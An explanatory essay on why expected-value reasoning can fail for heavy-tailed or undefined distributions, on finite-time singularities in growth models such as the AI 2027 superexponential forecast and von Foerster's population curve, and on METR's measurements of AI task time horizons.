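# Unbounded AI progress, undefined forecasts and expected-value reasoning

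## What does it mean for a future to have no expected value?

Expected value is the usual way to compare options with uncertain outcomes. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Economists use it to assess investments and insurance, and philosophers use it to assess moral choices. In debates about advanced AI, people use it to ask questions such as how much a society should give up now to lower the risk of a later catastrophe. The method works only if the sum has a definite value. In some models of the future it does not, even though every outcome has a finite value and a known probability. The same problem can arise in a game that awards prizes based on flips of a fair coin, if the prizes are chosen in a particular way.

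### Value and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery in which 50% of tickets pay $100, 30% pay $300 and 20% pay $200. Multiplying each prize by its probability and adding the results ($50 + $90 + $40) gives an expected value of $180. No single ticket pays that amount, but someone who bought very many tickets would receive roughly $180 per ticket. The expected value also allows the lottery to be compared with a sure sum of money, so a ticket is a good buy at $150 but not at $200.

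Many people would turn down some bets that they should take under this rule. Offered a sure $1 million or an even chance of $2.1 million, most would probably take the sure million, although the bet has the higher expected value ($1.05 million). Decision theorists account for such preferences by assigning each outcome a utility, a number that represents how good the outcome is for the purpose of choosing under risk. If someone's utility is the square root of the money received, the sure million has a utility of 1,000 and the bet has an expected utility of about 725. The sure million now ranks higher because the same averaging rule is applied to utilities instead of dollars.

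The distinction also holds when money has nothing to do with the choice. A moral theory might measure the value of a future by the total welfare of everyone who lives in it, so that twice as many equally good lives have twice the value. As Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, explains, it does not follow that utility doubles too. Utility can be any function of value that always rises when value rises, and it may rise more and more slowly. Someone who sets utility equal to value is risk-neutral, and the games below are hardest on that person. (Confusingly, moral philosophers often use "utility" as a word for welfare itself.)

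### A sum that grows past every limit

Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem behind the St Petersburg game in a 1713 letter. In the modern version, a player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n units of value. The probability of this is 1/2^n, so each outcome adds 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 to the expected value. There are infinitely many outcomes, so the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without bound.

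In the St. Petersburg game, the player wins 2 half the time and no more than 4 three-quarters of the time. The chance of winning more than 1,000 is 1 in 512. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected value is infinite, so a risk-neutral player should pay any finite sum to play once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* presents an argument by Hájek and Nover against treating this result as a trick of infinite sums. If the game is shortened so that it ends without a prize when ten tosses bring no heads, its expected value is 10. With a limit of a thousand tosses, it is 1,000. The full game is at least as good as every shortened version, so no finite price looks too high.

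Gabriel Cramér answered in 1728 that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If utility is the square root of money, his version of the game, with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, is worth only about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli published a similar answer ten years later, using the logarithm instead of the square root. This resolves the game with Cramér's prizes, but Karl Menger noted in 1934 that larger prizes bring the infinity back. If the prizes are 4^n instead of 2^n, their square roots are 2^n, and the expected utility is infinite. Some set of prizes will do the same for any utility function that has no upper limit, however slowly it rises.

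The St Petersburg game has an infinite expected value, so it still ranks above every option with a finite one. But expected value cannot rank it against other games whose expected value is also infinite. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that a one-half chance of playing the game has the same expected value (positive infinity) as playing it for certain, and so does a game with every prize doubled.

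### A sum that depends on the order of adding

In *Vexing expectations*, Nover and Hájek (2004) changed the prizes and made the problem worse. In their Pasadena game, the player again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses the same amount when n is even, so the payoff is (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n. The table compares the two games.

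| First heads on toss | Probability | St Petersburg payoff | Payoff × probability | Pasadena payoff | Payoff × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 | 32/5 | 1/5 |
| n | 1/2^n | 2^n | 1 | (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n | (−1)^(n−1)/n |

Added from top to bottom, the numbers in the last column approach a total of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. This total can't simply be taken as the expected value, because it depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose we repeatedly take one positive term and then two negative ones: 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … Subtracting the first negative term in each group from the positive term before it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is the original series with every term halved, so the total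 is now about 0.35. Taking two positive terms for each negative one gives about 1.04, as Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014) show in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*.

Riemann's rearrangement theorem, a nineteenth-century result, says that the terms of a conditionally convergent series can be reordered to reach any total. ThatsMaths' *Random Harmonic Series* (2016) gives the first steps of the construction.

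1. Add positive terms until the running total passes the target: 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 is about 1.53.
2. Add negative terms until it falls below: subtracting 1/2 leaves about 1.03.
3. Go back to the positive terms. The next five, from 1/7 to 1/15, bring the total to about 1.52. Subtracting 1/4 takes it down to 1.27, and so on without end.

The recipe uses every term exactly once. It can always continue, because the remaining positive terms add up to infinity, and so do the sizes of the remaining negative ones. The terms shrink towards zero, so the overshoots do too, and the total converges to 1.5. The recipe also works for a target of −40 or a million, though more slowly. A variant of it makes the total diverge to plus or minus infinity.

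Vallentyne and Lauwers give the exact test, which is to add the positive terms and the negative terms separately. If at least one of these two sums is finite, the whole sum has a value, possibly an infinite one, that doesn't depend on the order of adding. If both are infinite, the whole sum has no order-independent value, and the expectation is undefined. The St Petersburg game has no negative terms, so its expectation is defined, though infinite. In the Pasadena game both sums are infinite, so its expectation is undefined, not infinite.

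Nover and Hájek use a story to argue against calculating the expected value by adding terms in the order of the tosses. The organisers of the game write each payoff on its own card, drop the cards and pick them up in a new order. The game has not changed, because the same tosses bring the same prizes with the same probabilities, but anyone who computes the expected value by reading down the stack now gets a different number. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2022), a reply to their paper, argues that the problem is too many conflicting verdicts, where Nover and Hájek see no verdict, and defends the idea that order properly matters to the theory. That defence has some appeal for a coin game, since the tosses come one after another. It is much harder to see what would correspond to the first toss in a probability distribution over possible futures.

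An undefined expected value becomes a practical problem when someone must choose between the Pasadena game and another option. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, compares the game with a sure payoff of 100. An undefined number is neither above nor below 100, so a rule that ranks options by expectation alone permits either choice. By the same reasoning, it permits either choice when the alternative is a sure loss of 100. Nover and Hájek built the Altadena game by adding one unit to every Pasadena payoff. Altadena is therefore better however the coin lands, but the rule does not rank it higher.

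### The Cauchy distribution

A quantity that varies continuously can also lack an expected value, with no coins involved. Suppose a person stands one metre from an endless straight wall and points a laser at it in a random direction, with all angles from far left to far right equally likely. The spot's position, measured in metres to the right (positive) or left (negative) of the nearest point on the wall, follows the Cauchy distribution, whose probability density at x is 1/(π(1 + x²)). Its graph is a symmetric hump around zero that resembles the bell curve, but extreme values are much more likely. The spot lands more than 10 metres away about one time in 16, and more than 1,000 metres away about one time in 1,600, so going a hundred times as far makes the result only about a hundred times rarer. A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls so slowly that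 they can dominate the average or leave it undefined.

For a continuous distribution, the expected value is the integral of x times its density. For the standard Cauchy distribution, the part of this integral from 0 to A is ln(1 + A²)/(2π), which grows without limit as A grows. The part from −A to 0 is the same amount with a minus sign. The positive and negative parts are therefore both infinite, so the distribution has no expected value, for the same reason that the Pasadena game has none.

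The two mirror-image sides cancel to zero if the integral runs from −A to A and A then grows, but the definition of a mean doesn't require both ends to move outward at the same speed. If the integral runs from −A to 2A, it approaches ln 2/π, about 0.22, as A grows. If it runs from −A to A², it grows without limit. This is the continuous version of the dropped stack of cards. Symmetry does fix the median, the point with half the probability on each side, at zero.

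More observations do not help either. NIST's *Cauchy Distribution*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, states that 1,000 data points give no better an estimate of the mean than a single point does. The average of a thousand draws from a Cauchy distribution has exactly the same distribution as one draw, because occasionally one draw is large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones combined.

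Real quantities may have limits, and a Cauchy distribution with its far ends cut off does have a mean. How much this helps depends on the purpose. John D. Cook's *The Cauchy distribution's counter-intuitive behavior* (2024) points out that, for someone estimating from data, a missing mean and a mean too variable to estimate are the same in practice. Someone computing an expected value from a known distribution does get an answer after the ends are cut off, but it can depend on where the cuts fall, as the 0.22 above illustrates.

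### One small chance is enough

Such games matter outside philosophy because they can also leave ordinary options without an expected value. Suppose an option worth 50 for certain is changed so that, with a probability of one in a billion, the player faces the Pasadena game instead. The positive part of the new sum is slightly under 50 plus a billionth of 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, which is infinite because a billionth of an infinite sum is still infinite. The negative part is infinite for the same reason. The mixture therefore has no expected value, and the same is true for any probability above zero, however small.

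Hájek and Smithson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, apply this to a choice between pizza and Chinese food. If the diner gives any credence to ending up in a Pasadena game after either meal, expected utility cannot rank the two dinners. If the chance of playing is one in a billion, the positive Pasadena terms add up to one unit of expected utility only at a toss whose number has about 870 million digits. One can reasonably suspect that such remote outcomes should not affect the choice of dinner, but expected-value theory as it stands has no rule for leaving them out.

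Another way to resist is to deny that the probability is above zero. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, since no bank has unlimited funds. Hájek and Smithson reply that even the slightest credence in the bank's promise is enough. Wilkinson more cautiously allows that a person might know, perhaps from some physical law, that nobody will ever play the Pasadena game, and might then rightly give it probability zero. Wilkinson's main case relies instead on a model of how life might spread and die out over the very long run.

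If the total value of the world is an ordinary near-term amount plus a later amount with a Pasadena or Cauchy distribution, the total has no expected value either. The exception is when the near-term amount is reliably high when the later amount is low, and there is no evident reason to expect that.

### Three different failures

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice describes expected utility theory as having three parts: a utility for each outcome, a probability for each event, and a rule for averaging the utilities using the probabilities. In the Pasadena and Cauchy cases, the utilities and probabilities are defined, but the averaging rule gives no result. Questions about the future of AI can also lack an answer for two other reasons, and the three kinds of failure are easy to confuse.

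Suppose a researcher fits past AI progress with the formula 1/(2035 − t), where t is the date in years. The formula gives 1 at the start of 2034, 2 in the middle of that year and 10 about five weeks before its end. At the start of 2035 it divides by zero, so it has no value there and can't extend the growth past that date. The formula involves no probabilities. Anyone who wants a figure for 2036 needs a different model.

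Suppose a forecaster assigns a definite probability to every range of total value that a future with advanced AI might have, and these probabilities follow a Cauchy distribution. The forecaster can state the chance that the future is better than the present, the median outcome, and the odds of a disaster of any given size, but not the expected value, because a Cauchy distribution has none. A utility scale with a highest and a lowest value would give an expected utility to use instead, but it would no longer treat each further unit of value as equally important.

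An expected value can be unavailable because nobody can justify the probability it requires. Suppose one well-informed person puts the chance that an AI system far more capable than any yet built would keep to its designers' aims at 1 per cent, another puts it at 60 per cent, and there is no track record that would require either to change their estimate. If the good outcome has value 100 and the bad one 0, the expected value is 1 or 60, depending on which estimate is used, and there is no reason to use one over the other. Some philosophers would work with the whole range, an imprecise probability. In harder cases, a person may have no basis for saying which of two acts has the better long-run consequences, a condition known as cluelessness. Limiting utility would not resolve the disagreement about the AI system, because the values are already bounded. Better evidence might narrow that disagreement,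 unlike the problem with a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean however much evidence is collected.

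## What does a growth curve predict when it reaches infinity at a fixed date?

A formula such as 1/(2035 − t), which is undefined at t = 2035, follows from the simple assumption that the larger a quantity is, the higher its percentage growth rate. People have assumed this, with some reason, about world population, economic output and the abilities of AI systems. More people have more ideas, richer societies spend more on research, and capable AI systems can help to build better ones.

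### The growth equation

Let x be the quantity that grows, and suppose that

dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

for some positive constant a. The left side is the amount that x gains per unit of time. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^e, so everything depends on the sign of e. If e is negative, growth slows in percentage terms as x gets larger. If e is zero, the growth rate is always a, which is ordinary exponential growth. If e is positive, the growth rate keeps rising.

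Moving x to one side and integrating from a starting value x₀ gives, for any e other than zero,

x(t) = (x₀^(−e) − a·e·t)^(−1/e).

When e is positive, the expression in brackets falls at a steady rate and reaches zero at time

T = 1/(a·e·x₀^e).

The term in brackets is raised to a negative power, so x grows without bound as t approaches T. This is called a finite-time singularity. T is easier to remember as 1 divided by the product of e and the initial growth rate, which is a·x₀^e. Every curve in the table starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year.

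| e | Value after 10 years | Value after 50 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 6 | never |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | never |
| 0 | 2.7 | 148 | never |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | in year 100 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | no value | in year 20 |

The curve with e = 0.1 reaches infinity at a fixed date, unlike the exponential curve, but after ten years the two are only about 5% apart. That is less than the error in much historical data.

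The bottom row has "no value" even though putting year 50 into the formula for e = 0.5 gives 0.44, an ordinary-looking number. That number has nothing to do with the growth process, which reaches infinity in year 20 and ends there.

Doubling times lead to the same result. Each time x doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^e, so the next doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the last. The doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum, so x doubles infinitely many times in a finite period.

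Growth can also speed up forever without a singularity. Trammell and Korinek's survey of economic models, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, distinguishes two cases. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. The word "superexponential" covers both, so evidence that growth has accelerated is not yet evidence of a singularity.

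### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*, along with a model of when a company would first have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended a trend in time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. That version started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that the best system succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes.

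The forecasters gave a little over 40% of their probability to a "superexponential" case. In it the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so 4.05 months, then about 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

Counted from the start of 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in the autumn of 2028. In terms of the growth equation, 2^(−e) is 0.9, so e is about 0.15. (Strictly, these are months of progress at the 2024 pace. Another part of the model shortened the wait in calendar time, to allow for AI systems speeding up AI research.)

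The 10% was a judgement, and the waiting times depend heavily on it. The next table gives them in months for other values, and shows when the horizon passes two levels, 256 hours (ten doublings) and ten years of 2,000 working hours each. Of the two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon close to the first level, and Eli Lifland thought it would need one close to the second.

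| Each doubling is shorter by | Horizon passes 256 hours | Horizon passes ten working years | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which calculates a value for the curve past the date when it reaches infinity. The curve is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), with t in months, so it reaches infinity at t = 45. At the start of 2030, t is 60 and the bracket equals −1/3. A negative number raised to a power that isn't whole gives a complex number, and titotal's calculation returned −2542 − 11372i, which isn't a meaningful number of hours or minutes.

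The starting horizon does not appear in 4.5/0.1 either. Even if the horizon started at a nanosecond and the threshold for a superhuman coder were a trillion years, the curve would reach it before the end of 2029.

titotal granted that a formula which breaks down eventually may still be a fair approximation for a while. I think the more damaging criticism is another one, about the choice of curve. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the data almost equally well. One was the AI 2027 type and gave an infinite horizon by 2030. The other also accelerated but stayed finite, and gave a horizon of a few months. There were only 11 data points to choose between them.

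The forecasters later published a long reply. They accepted the algebra about the starting horizon but not the conclusion. They argued that the doubling time depends on the level of ability, so lowering the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In terms of the growth equation, the critique holds the initial growth rate fixed, while the reply holds the constant a fixed. A start at 15 nanoseconds lies about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. With a held fixed, the first doubling from there would take about 16 years and the singularity would be about 163 years away. This answers the objection that the starting point cannot matter, but the date is no better supported, since it is still a measured doubling time divided by a percentage that the forecasters chose.

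They did find mistakes. The published code implied that help from AI had made AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of that help was between 3% and 30%. Fixing this error alone delayed the median arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months. Together, the corrections and improvements, including some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029, nearly doubling the wait from publication. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters still kept the curve, and wrote that they should have given superexponential growth more weight.

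The two sides also disagree about whether an infinite time horizon means anything. For titotal, it would mean a task that a person could finish only with unlimited time, which makes little sense as a target. The forecasters define a task's length by how long successful people take to finish it. They argue that if an AI system is better than people at tasks of every length, its success rate may never drop below 80%, so no finite number would describe its horizon. They accept that success might keep falling as tasks get longer, which would keep the horizon finite, but they think this is less likely.

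On their definition, an infinite horizon is a feature of the measuring scale. A chess program that never loses to a human has infinite odds of winning, but the program itself is finite, and a better one may appear next year. So if AI systems come to surpass people at every length of task, there is a decent argument that the horizon becomes infinite at some point. This argument doesn't establish when that would happen, or that the acceleration has begun. Lifland guessed, from experience with coding projects, that the acceleration would become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months.

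### When the date is uncertain

Suppose the first doubling is equally likely to take any time between 3 and 6 months, and each later doubling is still 10% shorter than the one before. The singularity is then equally likely to fall anywhere between month 30 and month 60. What is the expected time horizon at month 36?

With a probability of 20% the singularity has already happened, and the curve has no value to put into the average. Leaving those cases out does not help. In the other cases the singularity may lie just ahead, and the closer it is, the longer the horizon. Near the singularity date T, the horizon at month 36 is proportional to 1/(T − 36)^6.58, and the integral of this over all dates down to month 36 is infinite. The power is 1/e, so the same thing happens whenever e is 1 or less and the singularity could come immediately after the date in question. (Oddly, a smaller e puts the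 singularity further off but makes the final approach steeper.)

The tail here is far heavier than that of the Cauchy distribution, where a result a hundred times as large is about a hundred times rarer. If the singularity is still to come, a very long horizon has to grow almost a hundredfold for its probability to halve. The expected value is infinite if a longer horizon always brings proportionately greater benefits, but undefined if it brings proportionate benefits in some futures and proportionate losses in others, as in the Pasadena game.

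Unlike the mean, other summaries of the forecast still have finite values. The median singularity date is month 45, and a curve that reaches infinity then has a horizon of about five working years at month 36, so that is the median horizon at month 36. The chance that the horizon has passed ten working years by month 36 is about 46%, and the median date for passing ten years is month 37. Such dates remain well defined because a curve that reaches infinity still passes ten years on a definite day. The median horizon is finite only until month 45. After that, more than half of the probability lies on curves that have already reached infinity, so the median has no finite value either.

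One could cap the horizon at, say, a thousand years and count every longer horizon as a thousand. The average at month 36 is then finite, but at least a fifth of the probability is at the cap, so raising the cap tenfold raises the average roughly tenfold. AI 2027 mostly avoids the problem because it gives a distribution of arrival dates.

### World population and world output

The best-known singularity date is Friday 13 November 2026. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted a curve to some 2,000 years of world population estimates and found that it reached infinity on that day. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and the actual population began to fall below it around 1993.

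The doubling times show the slowdown. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts the first billion people in 1804, the second in 1927 and the fourth in 1974, so one doubling took 123 years and the next took 47. On von Foerster's curve, the population would have doubled again around 2000, but it didn't reach 8 billion until 2022. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law.

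*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world output from the year 1 to 1973 with the curve 227,906/(1987 − t), where t is the year and output is in billions of 1990 dollars. The curve accounts for 99.6% of the variation, but it reaches infinity in 1987, 14 years after the last data point.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tried to take both the good fit and its absurd consequence seriously. Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation, which makes actual history one of many possible paths, and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The estimated exponent e was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. An explosion was all but certain in the fitted model, despite the hope that randomness would make it possible but not inevitable. The median date was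 2047, and the companion essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) reports a 95% range of 16 years either way.

A singularity 28 years after 2019, with e = 0.55, implies a growth rate of about 6.5% in 2019, ignoring the shocks and the model's smaller terms. World output had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7% a year. Roodman's own tests also found that growth since 1960 has been slower than the model predicts, while growth in the nineteenth century was faster. The predicted date also depends on the data used. For population alone, the median explosion date is 2175, and for output per person, the median simulated path explodes by 6600 BCE.

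Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points to falling birth rates to explain why growth sped up for ten thousand years and then settled down. For most of history, extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That feedback loop broke once richer societies stopped having more children. An earlier post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, notes that models with diminishing returns to research can produce superexponential growth while the loop operates, and that steady growth since 1880 is unsurprising under these models. AI might restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more computers and run more AI researchers on them. The ancient data would then regain some relevance, but they would remain a poor guide to the date.

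Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, examine possible mechanisms for such growth. If machines did all the work of producing goods, output would be proportional to capital multiplied by the level of technology, A. Growth would accelerate as technology improved but stay finite at every date. If machines also did all the research, A would increase at a rate roughly proportional to A^(1+φ), where φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. This is the growth equation with φ in place of e, so a positive φ gives a singularity.

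They also examine what happens when some tasks resist improvement. If production needs every task, growth depends on the ones that are hard to speed up, and spending shifts towards them as everything else gets cheap. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, indefinitely. Growth stays steady, and about two-thirds of income still goes to labour, even though people do a shrinking share of the tasks.

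William Nordhaus, in work first circulated in 2015, looked in economic statistics for signs that a singularity was approaching, such as faster productivity growth and a rising capital share of income. Most of the signs were missing, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. The data predate today's AI systems. They are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because a curve with a small positive e looks almost exponential until late in its course.

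### Does growth have to level off?

No physical quantity can become infinite. Computation, for example, needs energy. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit that Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A conventional computer with a finite power supply can therefore perform only a limited number of operations per second.

How much such limits matter depends on how high they are. The curve with e = 0.5 that starts at 1 and reaches infinity in year 20 passes 1,000 less than eight months before the end and a million a week before. A ceiling at either level would remove the infinity but barely change the forecast for the first nineteen years. Roodman similarly concedes that the time inventions take to spread rules out infinite output, though output could still become enormous.

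The economy could also collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy took off as before and then fell to zero. He therefore reads the infinities as a sign that the system is unstable, which could mean a boom, a crash or some mixture of the two.

The more serious objections concern growth before it reaches the ceiling. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model of this process, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double for the first time, but reaches a thousand times its starting level by month 17.9 and becomes infinite at month 18. Thorstad holds that a claim like this starts out improbable and needs very strong evidence, and that fast growth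 in the past is not enough, as the population curve showed.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because firms put in vastly more labour and money as research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

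This is good evidence of rising difficulty, but rising difficulty does not determine the sign of e. Suppose each doubling of ability also doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and growth explodes. If it needs three times as much, it takes 1.5 times as long, and growth slows. The chip industry shows that effort can grow fast enough to offset rising difficulty for decades, but not that it can grow faster than difficulty for many more doublings. Nobody has measured how fast the two grow relative to each other for AI systems far beyond present ones.

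Bottlenecks are a harder objection to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest does not speed up, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and better software does not remove the need for them. Defenders can reply that AI systems may in time speed up construction too, or find methods that need less of it. That would be enough for a long run of rapid growth, but the growth rate would keep rising only if every essential step kept getting faster.

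Thorstad also observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in the Elo ratings of chess programs, and invites defenders to produce a measure that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared a year later, is such a measure. But Elo ratings would also qualify if converted to odds. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in points is exponential growth in odds. Output per year, or the number of experiments a laboratory completes in a month, leaves less room for choosing units, and a sustained rise in the growth rate of either would be much stronger evidence against Thorstad's position than any curve fitted to test scores.

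## How well have forecasts of AI progress held up?

The oldest forecasts of human-level AI are now close enough to their dates to begin judging them. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted it for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. All three compared computers with estimates of the human brain's operations per second. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the model behind AI 2027, calls this method's record surprisingly good. That is generous to Moravec's 2010 forecast, which was wrong, and the dates in the other forecasts have not yet passed.

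Forecasts have mostly shifted to earlier dates. Davidson's model, which estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, originally gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Surveys are harder to use. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. The 69-year gap suggests that few of them had a settled view.

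In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years up to 2025, which is impressive for a text written before ChatGPT. The reviewer also worked on AI 2027. Kokotajlo expected the US to limit chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

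### What a time horizon measures

Most of the argument since 2025 has turned on METR's time horizons. METR gives the same tasks to AI systems and to skilled people, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Each AI system tries every task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates success to length:

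ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. The number α reflects the system's ability, and β reflects how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the odds are even, which occurs when log₂(t) = α/β.

If the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour has odds of 2 to 1 on half-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on 15-minute tasks. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

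A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To estimate the task length at which a system has even odds of success, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so high because Opus 4.6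 failed too few long tasks to rule out a very long horizon. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress on a trend of one doubling every four months.

In Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Joel Becker of METR says that adding or removing one task could have moved a time-horizon estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. The choice of statistical method also matters more for long horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one error cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

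Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR might also struggle to find people with a month to spare.

### Has the trend held?

METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best systems had a horizon of about 50 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the pace might have picked up in 2024. Continuing the seven-month trend gives about two and a half hours for February 2026, but METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours that month. Even the bottom of the interval for that measurement is twice the predicted value. A doubling every four months would have given about five and a half hours, just inside the interval.

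People who knew the data well also guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes forecasting a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the researcher thought the forecast was much too low.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original pace. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design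 new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is probably because developers can reward a model automatically during training when its program runs or its proof is correct, but have no quick way to check whether it has chosen a good research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that progress had accelerated on three measures focused on programming and mathematics, and warned that other skills might not have sped up as much.

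Two recent reanalyses tested how far METR's numbers depend on its methods. The first, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), used results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. METR assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they fitted both versions to some families of tasks and predicted results on others, theirs was more accurate than the standard one on all twelve measures.

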